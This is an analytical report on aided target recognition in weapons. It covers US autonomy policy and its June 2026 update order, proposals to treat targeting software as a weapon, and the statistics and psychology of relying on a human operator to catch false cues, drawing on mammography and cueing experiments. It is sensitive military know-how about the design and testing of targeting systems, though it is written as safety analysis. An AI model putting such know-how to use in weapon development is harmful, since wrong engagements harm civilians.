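Many people, including some at the Pentagon, believe that the directive requires a "human in the loop". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report, quotes a defense official who cited the directive as maintaining that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

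The directive contains no such requirement. It defines weapons that can attack without further human intervention and explains how to get them approved. Its general rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and that human judgment need not mean manual control of a weapon but can mean broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because, as a 2018 government paper explains, the right level can differ between weapons, between types of warfare and even between functions of one weapon.

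A commander might therefore satisfy the rule by considering an autonomous weapon's limitations and who else could be in an area before sending it there, even if nobody approves the individual target. "Human in the loop" describes semi-autonomous weapons reasonably well, but it is not a condition that every weapon must meet.

The operator's check may not be permanent. Putting a gunner between the recognizer and the launcher is a design choice that exempts the system from the senior reviews. If the recognizer improves, or if gunners prove too slow, the policy allows the developer to remove the gunner and apply for those reviews.

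### The update ordered in June 2026

The directive may have changed already or may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. No news report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update that attracted no attention. By law, it must notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain its reasons. Unless a new version has come out, the 2023 text still applies.

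The memorandum itself does not mention cueing, semi-autonomous weapons or the senior reviews, so it changes nothing specific for systems that cue an operator. The update is supposed to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy. That policy directs agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be rigorously tested, reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The policy makes no exception for AI that only advises a person, so a strict reading could demand as much proof for a cueing system as for an autonomous one.

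If the Pentagon dropped the senior reviews as an unnecessary barrier, aided systems would not benefit directly, because they are already exempt. But a developer who now keeps the gunner partly to avoid the reviews would have one less reason to do so.

Some members of Congress are worried about the human role, including Senator Ruben Gallego, who told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, was less concerned about a revision because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. But he also thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law. The Senate's defense bill, as it stood in June, would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which would give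 the directive's phrase the force of law without making it more precise.

### Should target-selecting software count as a weapon?

The most ambitious proposal for the update would change what counts as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that people still apply the directive to the thing that explodes, such as a drone or a missile. The decision about what to strike is moving into software that combines reports from many sensors, chooses targets and assigns drones to them. Bondar and Mande write that one small attack drone in Ukraine can take three to six people to operate, including a commander who approves the strike, and that software is the only way to avoid needing so many people.

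Suppose such software spots a truck in video from one drone and sends a second, armed drone to destroy it. No operator chose the truck, but someone who examined only the armed drone might consider it semi-autonomous, because it attacks only the target the software assigned. The directive's current wording arguably already makes the software and the two drones together an autonomous system, and Bondar and Mande present their change as following the directive's logic.

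They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, whether inside a munition or software commanding one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. On this definition alone, most aided systems would keep their lighter treatment, because a recognizer that cues a gunner does not engage anything and the gunner still selects the target.

But CSIS goes further and suggests that the directive would then cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". The directive does not now apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons. It may therefore not cover a recognizer on an unarmed surveillance drone, even if an artillery crew fires at the positions the recognizer reports. Under the broader wording, that recognizer would presumably be treated like a semi-autonomous weapon. Its developers would still not need the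 senior reviews if a person selected the targets, but they would have to meet the directive's requirements for realistic testing, a clear interface and trained operators.

The proposal could also cover more weapons than it seems meant to, because it depends on what the software is capable of doing, while the current exemption depends on the modes in which a weapon is intended to work. If a recognizer is connected to a launcher and only a software lock makes it wait for the gunner, it might be "capable" of firing alone as soon as someone removes the lock. Counting that as autonomy would end the lighter treatment for many aided weapons. A workable rule would need to specify how hard it must be to bypass the operator.

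Bondar and Mande want the United States to start experimenting with autonomous weapons now, with the controlling software covered by the system of testing and accountability. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more modest update. The matter is becoming more urgent because the Pentagon is bringing its drone programs together under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027.

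British policy covers recognizers that have no weapon attached. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) gives, as its first example of software within its scope, software that detects, recognizes and identifies objects for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. It is a general policy on military AI and does not replace the approval process for weapons, so it is not an exact counterpart to the US directive. Projects can depart from requirements they cannot meet if they assess and manage the added risk.

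JSP 936 deals more directly with how a cue affects the person who receives it. It says that confidence in a system must be proportionate to how much people rely on it, whatever its level of autonomy. When AI advises an operator, the project should identify what other sources of information exist and where they come from, to understand how strongly the AI may influence the operator's decision. The project then includes that influence in its risk analysis. For the gunner with a single thermal image, the project would have to record that there is no other source.

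## How much testing of the recognizer can the operator's check replace?

Neither the safety standard nor Directive 3000.09 specifies how much testing a gunner's check can replace, but a program can estimate this with simple arithmetic if it has data on how often the gunner catches false cues. If the gunner catches nine in ten, the program can test the recognizer about a tenth as much. The reduction shrinks quickly if the gunner and the recognizer tend to be wrong about the same objects, and studies of breast cancer screening suggest that people and software often make the same mistakes.

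### The basic calculation

Suppose the recognizer examines a farm truck. Two things must go wrong before the operator attacks it: the recognizer must cue the truck, and the operator must accept the cue. For any object that is not a target, therefore,

chance of a wrong engagement = chance of a false cue × chance that the operator accepts it.

With a false-cue rate f and a catch rate c, that is f(1 − c). (If operators also attack objects that the recognizer has not cued, the program must add their mistakes about those.)

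Suppose also that a program will tolerate one wrong engagement per 10,000 non-targets, a limit invented for this example. If nobody checks the cues, testers must show that the recognizer's false-cue rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The simplest way is to run it on many non-targets and see no false cues. If the true rate were p, the chance of no false cues in n independent trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. About 30,000 trials without a false cue therefore give 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

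Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. It recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe.

With an operator who catches 90 percent of false cues, the recognizer can produce ten times as many without exceeding the limit, so testers need a tenth of the trials:

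| Operator's catch rate | Highest tolerable false-cue rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody checks) | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 300 |

The number of trials needed depends on the share of false cues that the operator accepts, so a small drop in a high catch rate can require many more trials. If the catch rate falls from 90 to 80 percent, the operator accepts twice as many false cues, and the number of trials must double. Suppose a program counted on 90 percent and stopped after 3,000 clean trials, but the operator caught only half of the false cues. The program would then have shown only that wrong engagements happen at most once per 2,000 non-targets, which is five times the limit.

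The operator's check cannot make up for a poor recognizer. If the software falsely cues 5 percent of non-targets, the operator must catch 99.8 percent of those false cues to stay within the limit.

Completing 3,000 trials without a false cue is also difficult. A recognizer with a true false-cue rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass only one time in 20. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 28,500. A single false cue during the test raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. The trials also have to be independent and typical of the places where the weapon will operate, and 3,000 video frames of one tractor are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Measuring the catch rate requires further trials with human operators, which reduces the saving.

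### When false cues look like targets

The calculation treats the catch rate as fixed, but it is an average over different kinds of false cue. Suppose an operator catches 95 percent of ordinary false cues, such as rocks and sheds, but only 30 percent of look-alikes, such as a tractor whose raised loader resembles a gun barrel. If look-alikes make up 20 percent of the false cues, the overall catch rate is

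0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 82 percent.

If they make up 80 percent, it drops to 43 percent, although the operator is as skilled as before. The number of clean trials needed to stay within the limit rises from 5,400 to 17,100.

The mix might change because the fighting moves from desert to farmland, or because the enemy puts out decoys. It can also change because the recognizer gets better. Suppose that the original recognizer produces 100 false cues per 100,000 non-targets, and that engineers retrain it so that it stops cueing most rocks and sheds:

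| Version | Ordinary false cues | Look-alike false cues | Catch rate | Wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 82% | 18 |
| Retrained | 5 | 20 | 43% | 14 |
| Retrained, with more look-alikes | 5 | 30 | 39% | 21 |

In the middle row, false cues fall by three quarters but wrong engagements fall by only about a fifth, because the operator was already catching nearly all the false cues that disappeared. The bottom row assumes that the retrained network relies more on vehicle shape and so cues a few more tractors. By itself, this network is a much better recognizer than the original, with about a third as many false cues, but the operator and recognizer together make more wrong engagements than before.

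A similar problem can arise with automated cars. Engineers would like to estimate the accident rate by multiplying the rate at which the driving software gets into danger by the share of dangers that a safety monitor fails to stop, because testing the two separately takes far less driving than waiting for accidents. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution "illusory", because the monitor's success rate depends on which dangers the driving software gets into. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car, saved it at successive stages of training, and replayed its crashes with a monitor that could apply the brakes. Training that made the network a safer driver could make the monitor less effective, sometimes so much that the car became less safe overall.

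The simulation was primitive, and its monitor was software that could not adapt as a person might. But adapting does not necessarily help people catch more errors. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyzes seven clinical case studies and describes a "dominance trap", in which people correct fewer of the software's errors when the software is much more accurate than they are. A catch rate measured with one version of a recognizer is therefore weak evidence about the next version, and developers tend to retrain learned recognizers often.

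### Why average error rates cannot simply be multiplied

A group at City University London worked out the general form of this problem while studying software that helps clinicians read mammograms. The software marks suspicious areas, and a clinician, called a reader, decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. This is much like aided target recognition, with the cancer as the target, the mark as the cue and the recall as the attack.

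Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, borrowed their method from engineers who study redundant computers. If the machine and the person each judge a case without influencing the other, then

chance that both fail = machine's average failure rate × person's average failure rate + covariance.

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for the machine also tend to be hard for the person. It is zero if difficulty for one is unrelated to difficulty for the other, and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly. An engineer can multiply the two averages only when the covariance is zero.

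The covariance can be large. Suppose that, for the original recognizer, 2,000 of the 100,000 non-targets are look-alikes. Testers measure the catch rate by drawing false boxes around randomly chosen non-targets, and the operator rejects 93.7 percent of them. Multiplying the averages predicts about 6 wrong engagements, but the true number is 18, and the covariance accounts for the difference. The recognizer cues 1 in 100 look-alikes but fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the other objects, so look-alikes make up a far larger share of what the operator sees in use than in the test. The basic calculation is right only if the catch rate is measured on false cues that this recognizer really produces, in the kind of scene where the weapon will operate.

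Engineers outside the military face a similar condition. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the functional safety standard IEC 61508 lets developers treat a learned component as not safety-related if a monitor guards it, but the monitor then inherits the component's safety requirements. Developers must also show that the two are sufficiently independent, which includes analyzing failures that a single cause could produce in both. If a gunner and a recognizer use the same thermal image, blur in that image is an obvious common cause.

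Strigini and his co-authors also made up an example, with realistic orders of magnitude, that shows which improvements to the software are worth having. It covers only patients who have cancer:

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Software misses the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses it when the software has marked it | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses it when the software has not | 18% | 90% |

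In ordinary screening, where 90 percent of the cancers are easy, readers using the software would miss 18.9 percent of all cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers tenfold would reduce this only to 18.7 percent, because readers usually find those cancers without help. The same cut on difficult cancers would reduce it to 17.1 percent, about eight times the gain, even though most of the software's misses are on easy cancers.

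The same reasoning applies to false cues. Removing 75 ordinary false cues from the original recognizer lowers wrong engagements from 18 to 14, while removing 15 of its look-alike cues lowers them to between 7 and 8. A developer who relies on an operator's check should therefore work first on the false cues that operators accept, even if the improvement would hardly show in a test of the software alone.

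### How often readers and software fail together

The City group was able to measure shared errors because a British trial had tested a commercial screening tool, the R2 ImageChecker, in an unusually thorough way. Fifty readers judged 180 cases, of which 60 were cancers, once with the tool's marks and once without. On average the tool made no significant difference. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, went back to the data and compared the readers' unaided decisions with the tool's output on the same images:

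| Mistakes by readers working without the tool | Where the tool was right | Where the tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 14.0% | 57.1% |
| Healthy patients recalled | 15.5% | 18.9% |

The tool was counted as wrong about a cancer if it failed to mark the right place, and wrong about a healthy patient if it marked anything. The reader and the tool both missed the cancer in 427 of the 2,994 decisions, compared with about 185 expected if their errors had been independent. The tool cannot have misled the readers, who could not see its marks when they made these decisions, but some cancers were hard for both.

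The overlap was much smaller, though still statistically significant, for false alarms, which are closer to the false cues that a gunner has to catch. The smaller overlap is encouraging for anyone who relies on an operator's check, but the measure is coarse. The tool marked at least one spot on more than four out of five healthy patients, and a reader might have recalled a patient because of a different spot.

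Readers correctly cleared 80 percent of the healthy patients who had false marks when they could see the marks and 81 percent when they could not, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues summarize a later analysis of individual spots, which was less reassuring. It covered more than 5,800 reports on the patients with cancer and found that false marks made readers more likely to mistake harmless features for cancer. This effect was larger than the help correct marks gave in judging real cancers. About 13.5 percent of the recalls were for the wrong spot, with or without the tool. A recall for the wrong spot can still save the patient, but firing at the wrong vehicle is an error even if there is a tank elsewhere in the picture.

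Choosing better operators has limited benefit. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) divided the trial's cancers into 45 easy ones, which most unaided readers found, and 15 difficult ones. The tool correctly marked 82 percent of the easy cancers and 27 percent of the difficult ones. Without the tool, the six best readers found 92 percent of the easy cancers but only 40 percent of the difficult ones. With it, their success on difficult cancers fell by 14.5 percentage points, whereas the other 44 readers gained 1.6 points on easy ones. The researchers chose these groups after looking at the data, and six readers are very few, so the harm to the best readers is not established and needs further study. The evidence is stronger that cancers difficult for readers also tend to be difficult for the tool.

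None of this gives a number that a weapons program could use. The tool dates from the 1990s, and human and software errors may overlap less on military targets than on tumors. In the US Army's old tests, people and recognizers confused different pairs of vehicles. But a vehicle that is distant, half hidden or deliberately disguised is likely to be hard for both.

An operator may also overrate agreement with the software. A gunner who sees a tank-like shape inside a box labeled "tank" might treat the label as independent confirmation, although the shape and the label come from the same pixels. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. It does no harm when the person and the AI have separate evidence, but when their evidence overlaps, the person counts the shared part twice.

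*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a limit for teams of a person and an AI that combine their judgments according to confidence. If both members are right 80 percent of the time, the team can outperform them only if their errors have a correlation below 0.8. If both are nearly perfect, the correlation must be near zero. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that current models do not naturally meet conditions of this kind in forecasting, and that prompting them to make different errors from people had little effect. A safety check has a lower bar to meet than these teams, because an operator who rejects even a few false cues reduces wrong engagements. But cutting a program's testing tenfold requires an operator who rejects nearly all of them, including the ones that fooled the software.

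### Why the base rate matters

One patient in three in the British trial had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 women who attend screening. A weapons test could easily be just as unrepresentative, because a range full of targets yields results faster.

The formula for wrong engagements gives the risk for each non-target, so it does not include the base rate. But the base rate changes the share of cues that are false, as in the earlier example with tanks, even when the recognizer is much better. Suppose a recognizer detects 95 percent of targets and falsely cues 1 in 1,000 non-targets. With nine non-targets for every target, 1,000 targets and 9,000 non-targets produce 950 correct cues and 9 false ones, so about 1 cue in 100 is false. If there are instead 1,000 non-targets for every target, the same 1,000 targets come with a million non-targets, which produce 1,000 false cues, so about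 half of all cues are false.

The share of attacks that hit the wrong object also depends on how common targets are. If the operator catches 90 percent of false cues in both areas and accepts every correct one, the system exactly meets the limit of one wrong engagement per 10,000 non-targets. About 1 attack in 1,000 then hits the wrong object in the target-rich area, compared with 100 of 1,050, or nearly one in ten, in the area where targets are rare. A program that sets its limit per non-target should therefore also calculate what share of attacks would be wrong where targets are scarcest, among the places it expects to use the weapon.

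The operator's 90 percent catch rate on a range full of targets may not hold in a town full of trucks either. Someone who has just seen 100 correct cues in a row may look at the next one less carefully than someone who has been rejecting every second cue. Alberdi and colleagues point to evidence that radiologists behave differently depending on how common disease is in the cases they see.

### Targets that the recognizer misses

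Checking cues does not recover targets the recognizer missed, and the operator may wrongly reject some that it detected. If the recognizer detects 95 percent of targets and the operator wrongly rejects one correct cue in ten, together they attack 85.5 percent of the targets.

To recover targets that the recognizer missed, the operator has to search the scene as well as judge the cues, and the search will find fewer of them if the operator tends to miss the same targets. In the British trial, readers working without the tool found 86 percent of the cancers that it had marked correctly but only 43 percent of those it had missed. Overall, they missed 24.7 percent of cancers without the tool. They would have missed 14.3 percent if they had recalled every cancer that the tool marked correctly as well as every one they found without it. With the tool they actually missed 24.2 percent, because they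 passed over some cancers that it had marked and missed others that they had found without it.

A missing cue can make a person's search worse than it would be without the tool. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, of which the tool had missed 20. Twenty readers saw the cases with the tool's output, and 19 others with similar experience saw them without it. The researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on any mammogram. When the tool had left a cancer's image entirely unmarked, readers without the tool recalled 54 percent of the patients, and readers with it recalled only 33 percent. The readers with the tool had apparently taken an unmarked image as a sign of health. They had some reason to, because the tool marked most images and seldom left one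 with a cancer completely unmarked.

The researchers had not randomly assigned readers to the two groups, and the tool missed far more cancers in this set than it normally would. In the original trial, the same readers worked with and without the tool. They missed 59 percent of the cancers the tool missed when they had its output and 57 percent when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. But *The message matters* cites several other experiments in which people missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them than when they had no software.

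Operators may miss fewer targets if they search each image before seeing the recognizer's cues. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants who searched first missed fewer cancers overall than participants who saw the cues from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. However, they missed 11 percent of the cancers that the software cued correctly, compared with 6 percent for the other group. A gunner could also search first, but would lose some of the speed that is the main reason for having cues.

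A developer could instead lower the recognizer's threshold so that it misses fewer targets, and leave the operator to reject the extra false cues. This would reduce the amount of testing that the operator's check can replace. If the operator catches 90 percent of false cues, the limit allows the recognizer a false-cue rate of 1 in 1,000. If the lower threshold brings the true rate to 1 in 2,000, the system is still within the limit, but the recognizer would fail the test of 3,000 clean trials more than three times in four. The developer would then need a longer test to show that the recognizer is good enough.

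## How do cues change what an operator looks at and what goes unseen?

A cue changes where an operator looks, which affects both their chance to reject a false cue and their chance to notice an object that has no cue. In experiments, people find a target much faster when a cue marks it, but they may overlook something more important nearby that has no cue. A gunner cued to one tank, for example, might miss a second tank or a group of civilians beside it. The evidence that cues speed up detection is strong, but the evidence that they make people miss uncued objects comes mostly from small experiments, and a larger US Army study did not clearly reproduce the effect.

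### How a cue shortens a search

Psychologists often describe a difficult visual search as a series of inspections. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, give the standard formula. If a scene contains n objects that are not the target, and a person needs time T to inspect and reject each one, an unaided search takes on average

a + nT/2,

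where a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. The formula divides by two because people find the target, on average, after inspecting half of the other objects. With a perfect cue, the person inspects only one object, and the time falls to a + T.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, a perfect cue cut search time from about 10 seconds to 5. Warden and colleagues calculate that a was 4.6 seconds and T was 0.29 seconds, which gives 9.8 seconds without a cue and 4.9 seconds with one in a scene with 36 other objects.

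A gunner spends almost all of the remaining 4.9 seconds confirming the target and responding, and would have the chance to notice a false cue during that time. In this model the cue does not change that time, but removes the time spent looking at other things. Someone who inspects objects in random order has an even chance of seeing any particular other object before finding the target. With a perfect cue the chance is close to zero, unless the object is near the target or on the way to it. A gunner could keep searching after finding the cued tank, but that would use up the time the cue saved.

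In *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*, Hulleman, Li and Wolfe (2025) tracked the eyes of 20 people who searched for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background. They concluded that cues affect where people look, not how well they process what they find. If the same is true of vehicles, a box around a blurry tractor makes the gunner look at it sooner but doesn't make it easier to distinguish from a tank.

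### Missing the more important target

The best-known evidence that cues can make people miss things comes from the University of Illinois. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) projected hilly terrain onto the walls of a small room and asked 16 people, half of them Army personnel, to search it for tanks, soldiers and land mines. Special glasses added symbols to the view, as a helmet display would. If the scene contained a tank, an arrow pointed toward it and turned into a lock-on mark once the tank was in view. Soldiers never had a cue, mines had one half the time, and the cues were always right.

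In one trial out of ten, the scene also contained a nuclear device, which never had a cue. It was always within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier, and it stood out more from the background than the other targets did. The researchers had told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else.

The mines are the fairest test of the cues because the same object appeared both with and without a cue. Participants found cued mines much faster than uncued ones, but did not find significantly more of them, since they eventually found more than 90 percent either way. They tended to turn to the right first, so they were slower to find targets on the left wall, but this difference disappeared for cued mines.

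The cues made participants worse at finding the nuclear device. Participants found 72 percent of the devices near an uncued soldier but only 53 percent of those near a cued tank. Psychologists call this attentional tunneling, in which a cue holds a person's attention so strongly that they miss other things.

The cue may not explain all the missed devices. Participants found about 98 percent of the tanks and soldiers but missed more than a quarter of the devices even when there was no cue nearby, probably because the devices were rare. A tank also looks different from a soldier and might have drawn attention away from the device without any cue. Each trial ended when the participant reported one object, so a cue that led quickly to the tank left less time to notice anything else. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the cue narrowed people's attention or ended the search early. Either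 effect could leave civilians near a tank unseen if the gunner fires as soon as the cue leads to it.

In a follow-up, *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens tested cues that were sometimes wrong. Sixteen military personnel flew a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets, with cues that were right either always or 75 percent of the time. The cues again helped people find expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones, but both effects were weaker when the cues were less reliable. Yeh's doctoral dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), likewise reports that people found more of the unexpected targets near a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable.

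If engineers retrain a recognizer so that more of its cues are right, operators may search the rest of the scene less carefully. The recognizer would then have to find more targets, not just give fewer false cues, to make up for those the operators no longer find. Even then, it would not cue an important object that it was never trained to recognize.

### Boxes and soft highlights in an Army experiment

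The US Army has since tested a task closer to aided target recognition. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), 40 active-duty soldiers wore virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes. Each guarded an entry point while a figure in uniform walked toward it among civilians. The soldier had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether to shoot the figure or let him pass, and also had to watch the windows of nearby buildings and report any civilian who appeared there.

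Every soldier did the task with bright boxes around people, with a soft glow around people, and with no cues. The simulated recognizer always marked the approaching figure, but it also had a one-in-three chance of marking each civilian. That usually put three or four false cues in view, so only 20 to 25 percent of the cues were on the approaching figure.

Neither type of cue made the soldiers look at the figure sooner or judge him more accurately. They misjudged 31 percent of the friendly figures and 15 percent of the enemy ones, partly because a third of the figures wore such an even blend of the two patterns that the soldiers judged them no better than chance. Soldiers reported the civilian in the window 87.5 percent of the time overall, and the cues did not noticeably change that rate. If the cues had caused tunneling, soldiers should have reported the civilian less often when cues were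 present.

The researchers acknowledge, however, that the experiment was not a demanding test for tunneling. The civilian appeared in about 80 percent of trials, always in one of four windows, and kept moving slightly. Soldiers reported him 72 percent of the time even when they never looked straight at him. He was much less surprising than a nuclear device that appeared in one trial out of ten.

The conditions also gave the cues little chance to help. The approaching figure could come from only four places, so the soldiers hardly needed to search for him. So many cues were false that the soldiers also had good reason to ignore them. The analysis excluded trials in which a soldier took more than five seconds to look at the figure. Cues might have helped most in those trials, although the share excluded was similar with and without cues.

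Neither boxes nor highlights were clearly better. With a box around the figure, soldiers let him come slightly closer before deciding, to 25 meters on average, compared with 27.3 meters with the soft highlight and 27.7 meters with no cue. But they found the soft highlight more frustrating than no cue, and several complained of eye discomfort, possibly because its grainy texture seemed to flicker as the figure moved. With the soft highlight, they also spent more time looking at roads, buildings and sky, but this did not help them notice the civilian in the window. If he appeared while they were looking at the approaching figure, soldiers with the soft highlight reported him 81 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent when his appearance did not depend on where they were looking. The researchers treat this difference as tentative.

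Soft highlights had seemed promising because they consistently beat hard-edged ones in earlier search experiments by Kneusel and Mozer. The Army researchers suggest that soft highlights may still work well on static images, such as satellite pictures. For a gunner watching moving people and vehicles, the box looks like the safer choice for now, mainly because soldiers found it less irritating, not because it improved their decisions.

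### Does a cue help the operator identify the target?

Finding an object sooner can leave more time to identify it. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017), twenty-eight soldiers searched a virtual environment for human targets, by day and by night, and judged whether each one was hostile or friendly. When an automatic system highlighted the targets, the soldiers were better at finding them, especially at night. They were also better at telling hostile people from friendly ones.

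In some conditions of the experiment, the system was more likely to detect hostile people than friendly ones, and in others the reverse. The mark was therefore a clue to whether a person was hostile or friendly, even without a label.

Suppose a scene contains equal numbers of hostile and friendly people, and the system marks 90 percent of the hostile ones and 45 percent of the friendly ones. Two-thirds of the marked people are then hostile. A soldier who knew this should need less visual evidence to call a marked person hostile than to call an unmarked person hostile. In signal detection theory, this is a shift in the decision criterion, which is the amount of evidence required before saying "hostile". It is different from a change in sensitivity, which is how well the soldier can tell the two groups apart.

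The soldiers in the experiment shifted their criterion in line with the system's bias, but less than was ideal. Psychologists call this a "sluggish beta", after the Greek letter that stands for the criterion. Reiner and colleagues suggest that telling operators about a known bias may help them identify targets.

That advice works only if operators also know who is likely to be in the area. If the same system is used in a town with ten friendly people for every hostile one, only one marked person in six is hostile. A soldier who learned on a training range that a mark usually means an enemy would be too quick to shoot there. Even in the first scene, one marked person in three is friendly, and requiring less evidence makes the soldier more likely to mistake that person for an enemy, even when the soldier's criterion is ideal.

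A mark could also make identification harder by covering the object, but something else must have caused the difficulty in the Illinois experiment. Participants told friend from foe by which way a tank or soldier faced, and the researchers worried that a lock-on mark might hide this. Participants identified targets less accurately when the symbols were locked to the scene than when they stayed in a fixed place on the display, and the Army personnel took 0.6 seconds longer. The same was true when identifying the soldiers in the scene, who had no lock-on mark.

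In the Army experiment, neither the box nor the glow covered the uniform, and the soldiers made no more errors with them than without. So a carefully drawn box does not seem to interfere much with identification at short range. Keeping the box clear of a moving vehicle only a few pixels wide would be harder, especially if the recognizer's estimate of the vehicle's position is unsteady.

Designers can avoid covering the scene by moving the cue to a separate screen, but the user then has to keep looking back and forth. *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) compares this drawback with the clutter of a helmet display.

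### What should a cue show?

A box shows where an object is. A display could also show what the operator should look for, which seems to encourage a more careful check. Warden and colleagues compared the two approaches with 56 psychology students, who wore see-through headsets and searched a room for one of 48 objects made of colored toy blocks. The students studied a picture of the target for five seconds before each search. During the search, they had an arrow pointing to the object, a small map marking its position, a copy of the picture that stayed in view, or no help.

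The arrow and the map made the students faster. The picture made them slower than they were with no help, because they still had to search and spent longer comparing objects with it. All three aids improved accuracy, which was about 65 percent without help.

For half of the students, 17 percent of the cues were wrong and indicated a similar-looking object while the real target was absent. When the cue was right, these students chose correctly 89 percent of the time with the arrow and 80 percent with the picture. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 13 percent with the arrow and 43 percent with the picture. Each student saw only two wrong cues of each type, so the last two percentages are rough, but the difference between them is large.

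This is probably because the picture let students compare the object with an image in front of them, while the arrow left them to rely on memory. A gunner's display might therefore show reference images of a T-72 and of common farm vehicles next to the boxed object. The experiment did not test a location cue and a picture together, so it does not show whether the combination would be as fast as the arrow and lead to as careful a check as the picture. A label that reads "tank" gives the gunner an answer but nothing to compare the object with.

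Designers also have to decide whether symbols should move with the scene or stay in a fixed place on the display. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull found that people noticed more of the nuclear devices when the symbols were locked to the scene, although the benefit was statistically clear only for devices near uncued soldiers. They attribute it to symbols such as the horizon line, which matched the real horizon and may have kept attention on the terrain. But Warden and colleagues cite a combined analysis of studies of aircraft head-up displays, in which matching symbols to the outside world helped pilots overall but made them worse at noticing events that the display did not show. The evidence is too mixed to assume that locking a box to a vehicle will help the gunner see what is around it.

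Another option is to show the recognizer's confidence. The Army study cites work by Cunningham and colleagues in which displaying the software's confidence reduced tunneling in tasks like reading medical scans. People can easily misread confidence shown by color or fuzziness, so the Army researchers suggest displaying it separately, next to an ordinary box. They did not test this, and their own cues showed no confidence. The display would also help only if the confidence were a reliable guide to whether a cue is correct. A learned recognizer can give a high score to a type of vehicle absent from its training data, and that seemingly precise score would give the gunner a reason to trust a false cue.

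The operator could instead search before any cues appear, which reduced missed cancers in the mammogram-style experiment described earlier. By the search formula, inspecting all 36 objects at 0.29 seconds each takes about 10 seconds, before the operator has looked at any cues. An analyst watching a road from a drone might have that long, but a tank crew under fire might not. A second operator could search without cues while the first checks them, which would preserve an independent search, but none of these experiments tested that arrangement.

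### How much do the experiments resemble targeting?

The gain in speed is the easiest result to generalize, because experiments have found it with students and Army personnel, toy blocks and simulated land mines, and several kinds of display. The gain should be larger when the cue replaces more searching, so a gunner scanning a wide, wooded landscape should benefit far more than the soldiers in the Army experiment, who had only four places to watch.

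The experiments are less informative about false cues. In all of them, the researchers decided what the simulated recognizer would mark. The Army's false cues fell at random on civilians who were not wearing camouflage, and the soldiers knew to ignore them. A real recognizer would more often mark things that resemble targets, such as a tractor with its loader raised, and the gunner would have to examine each one. That would leave less time to look elsewhere, so the Army's results may understate how much goes unseen.

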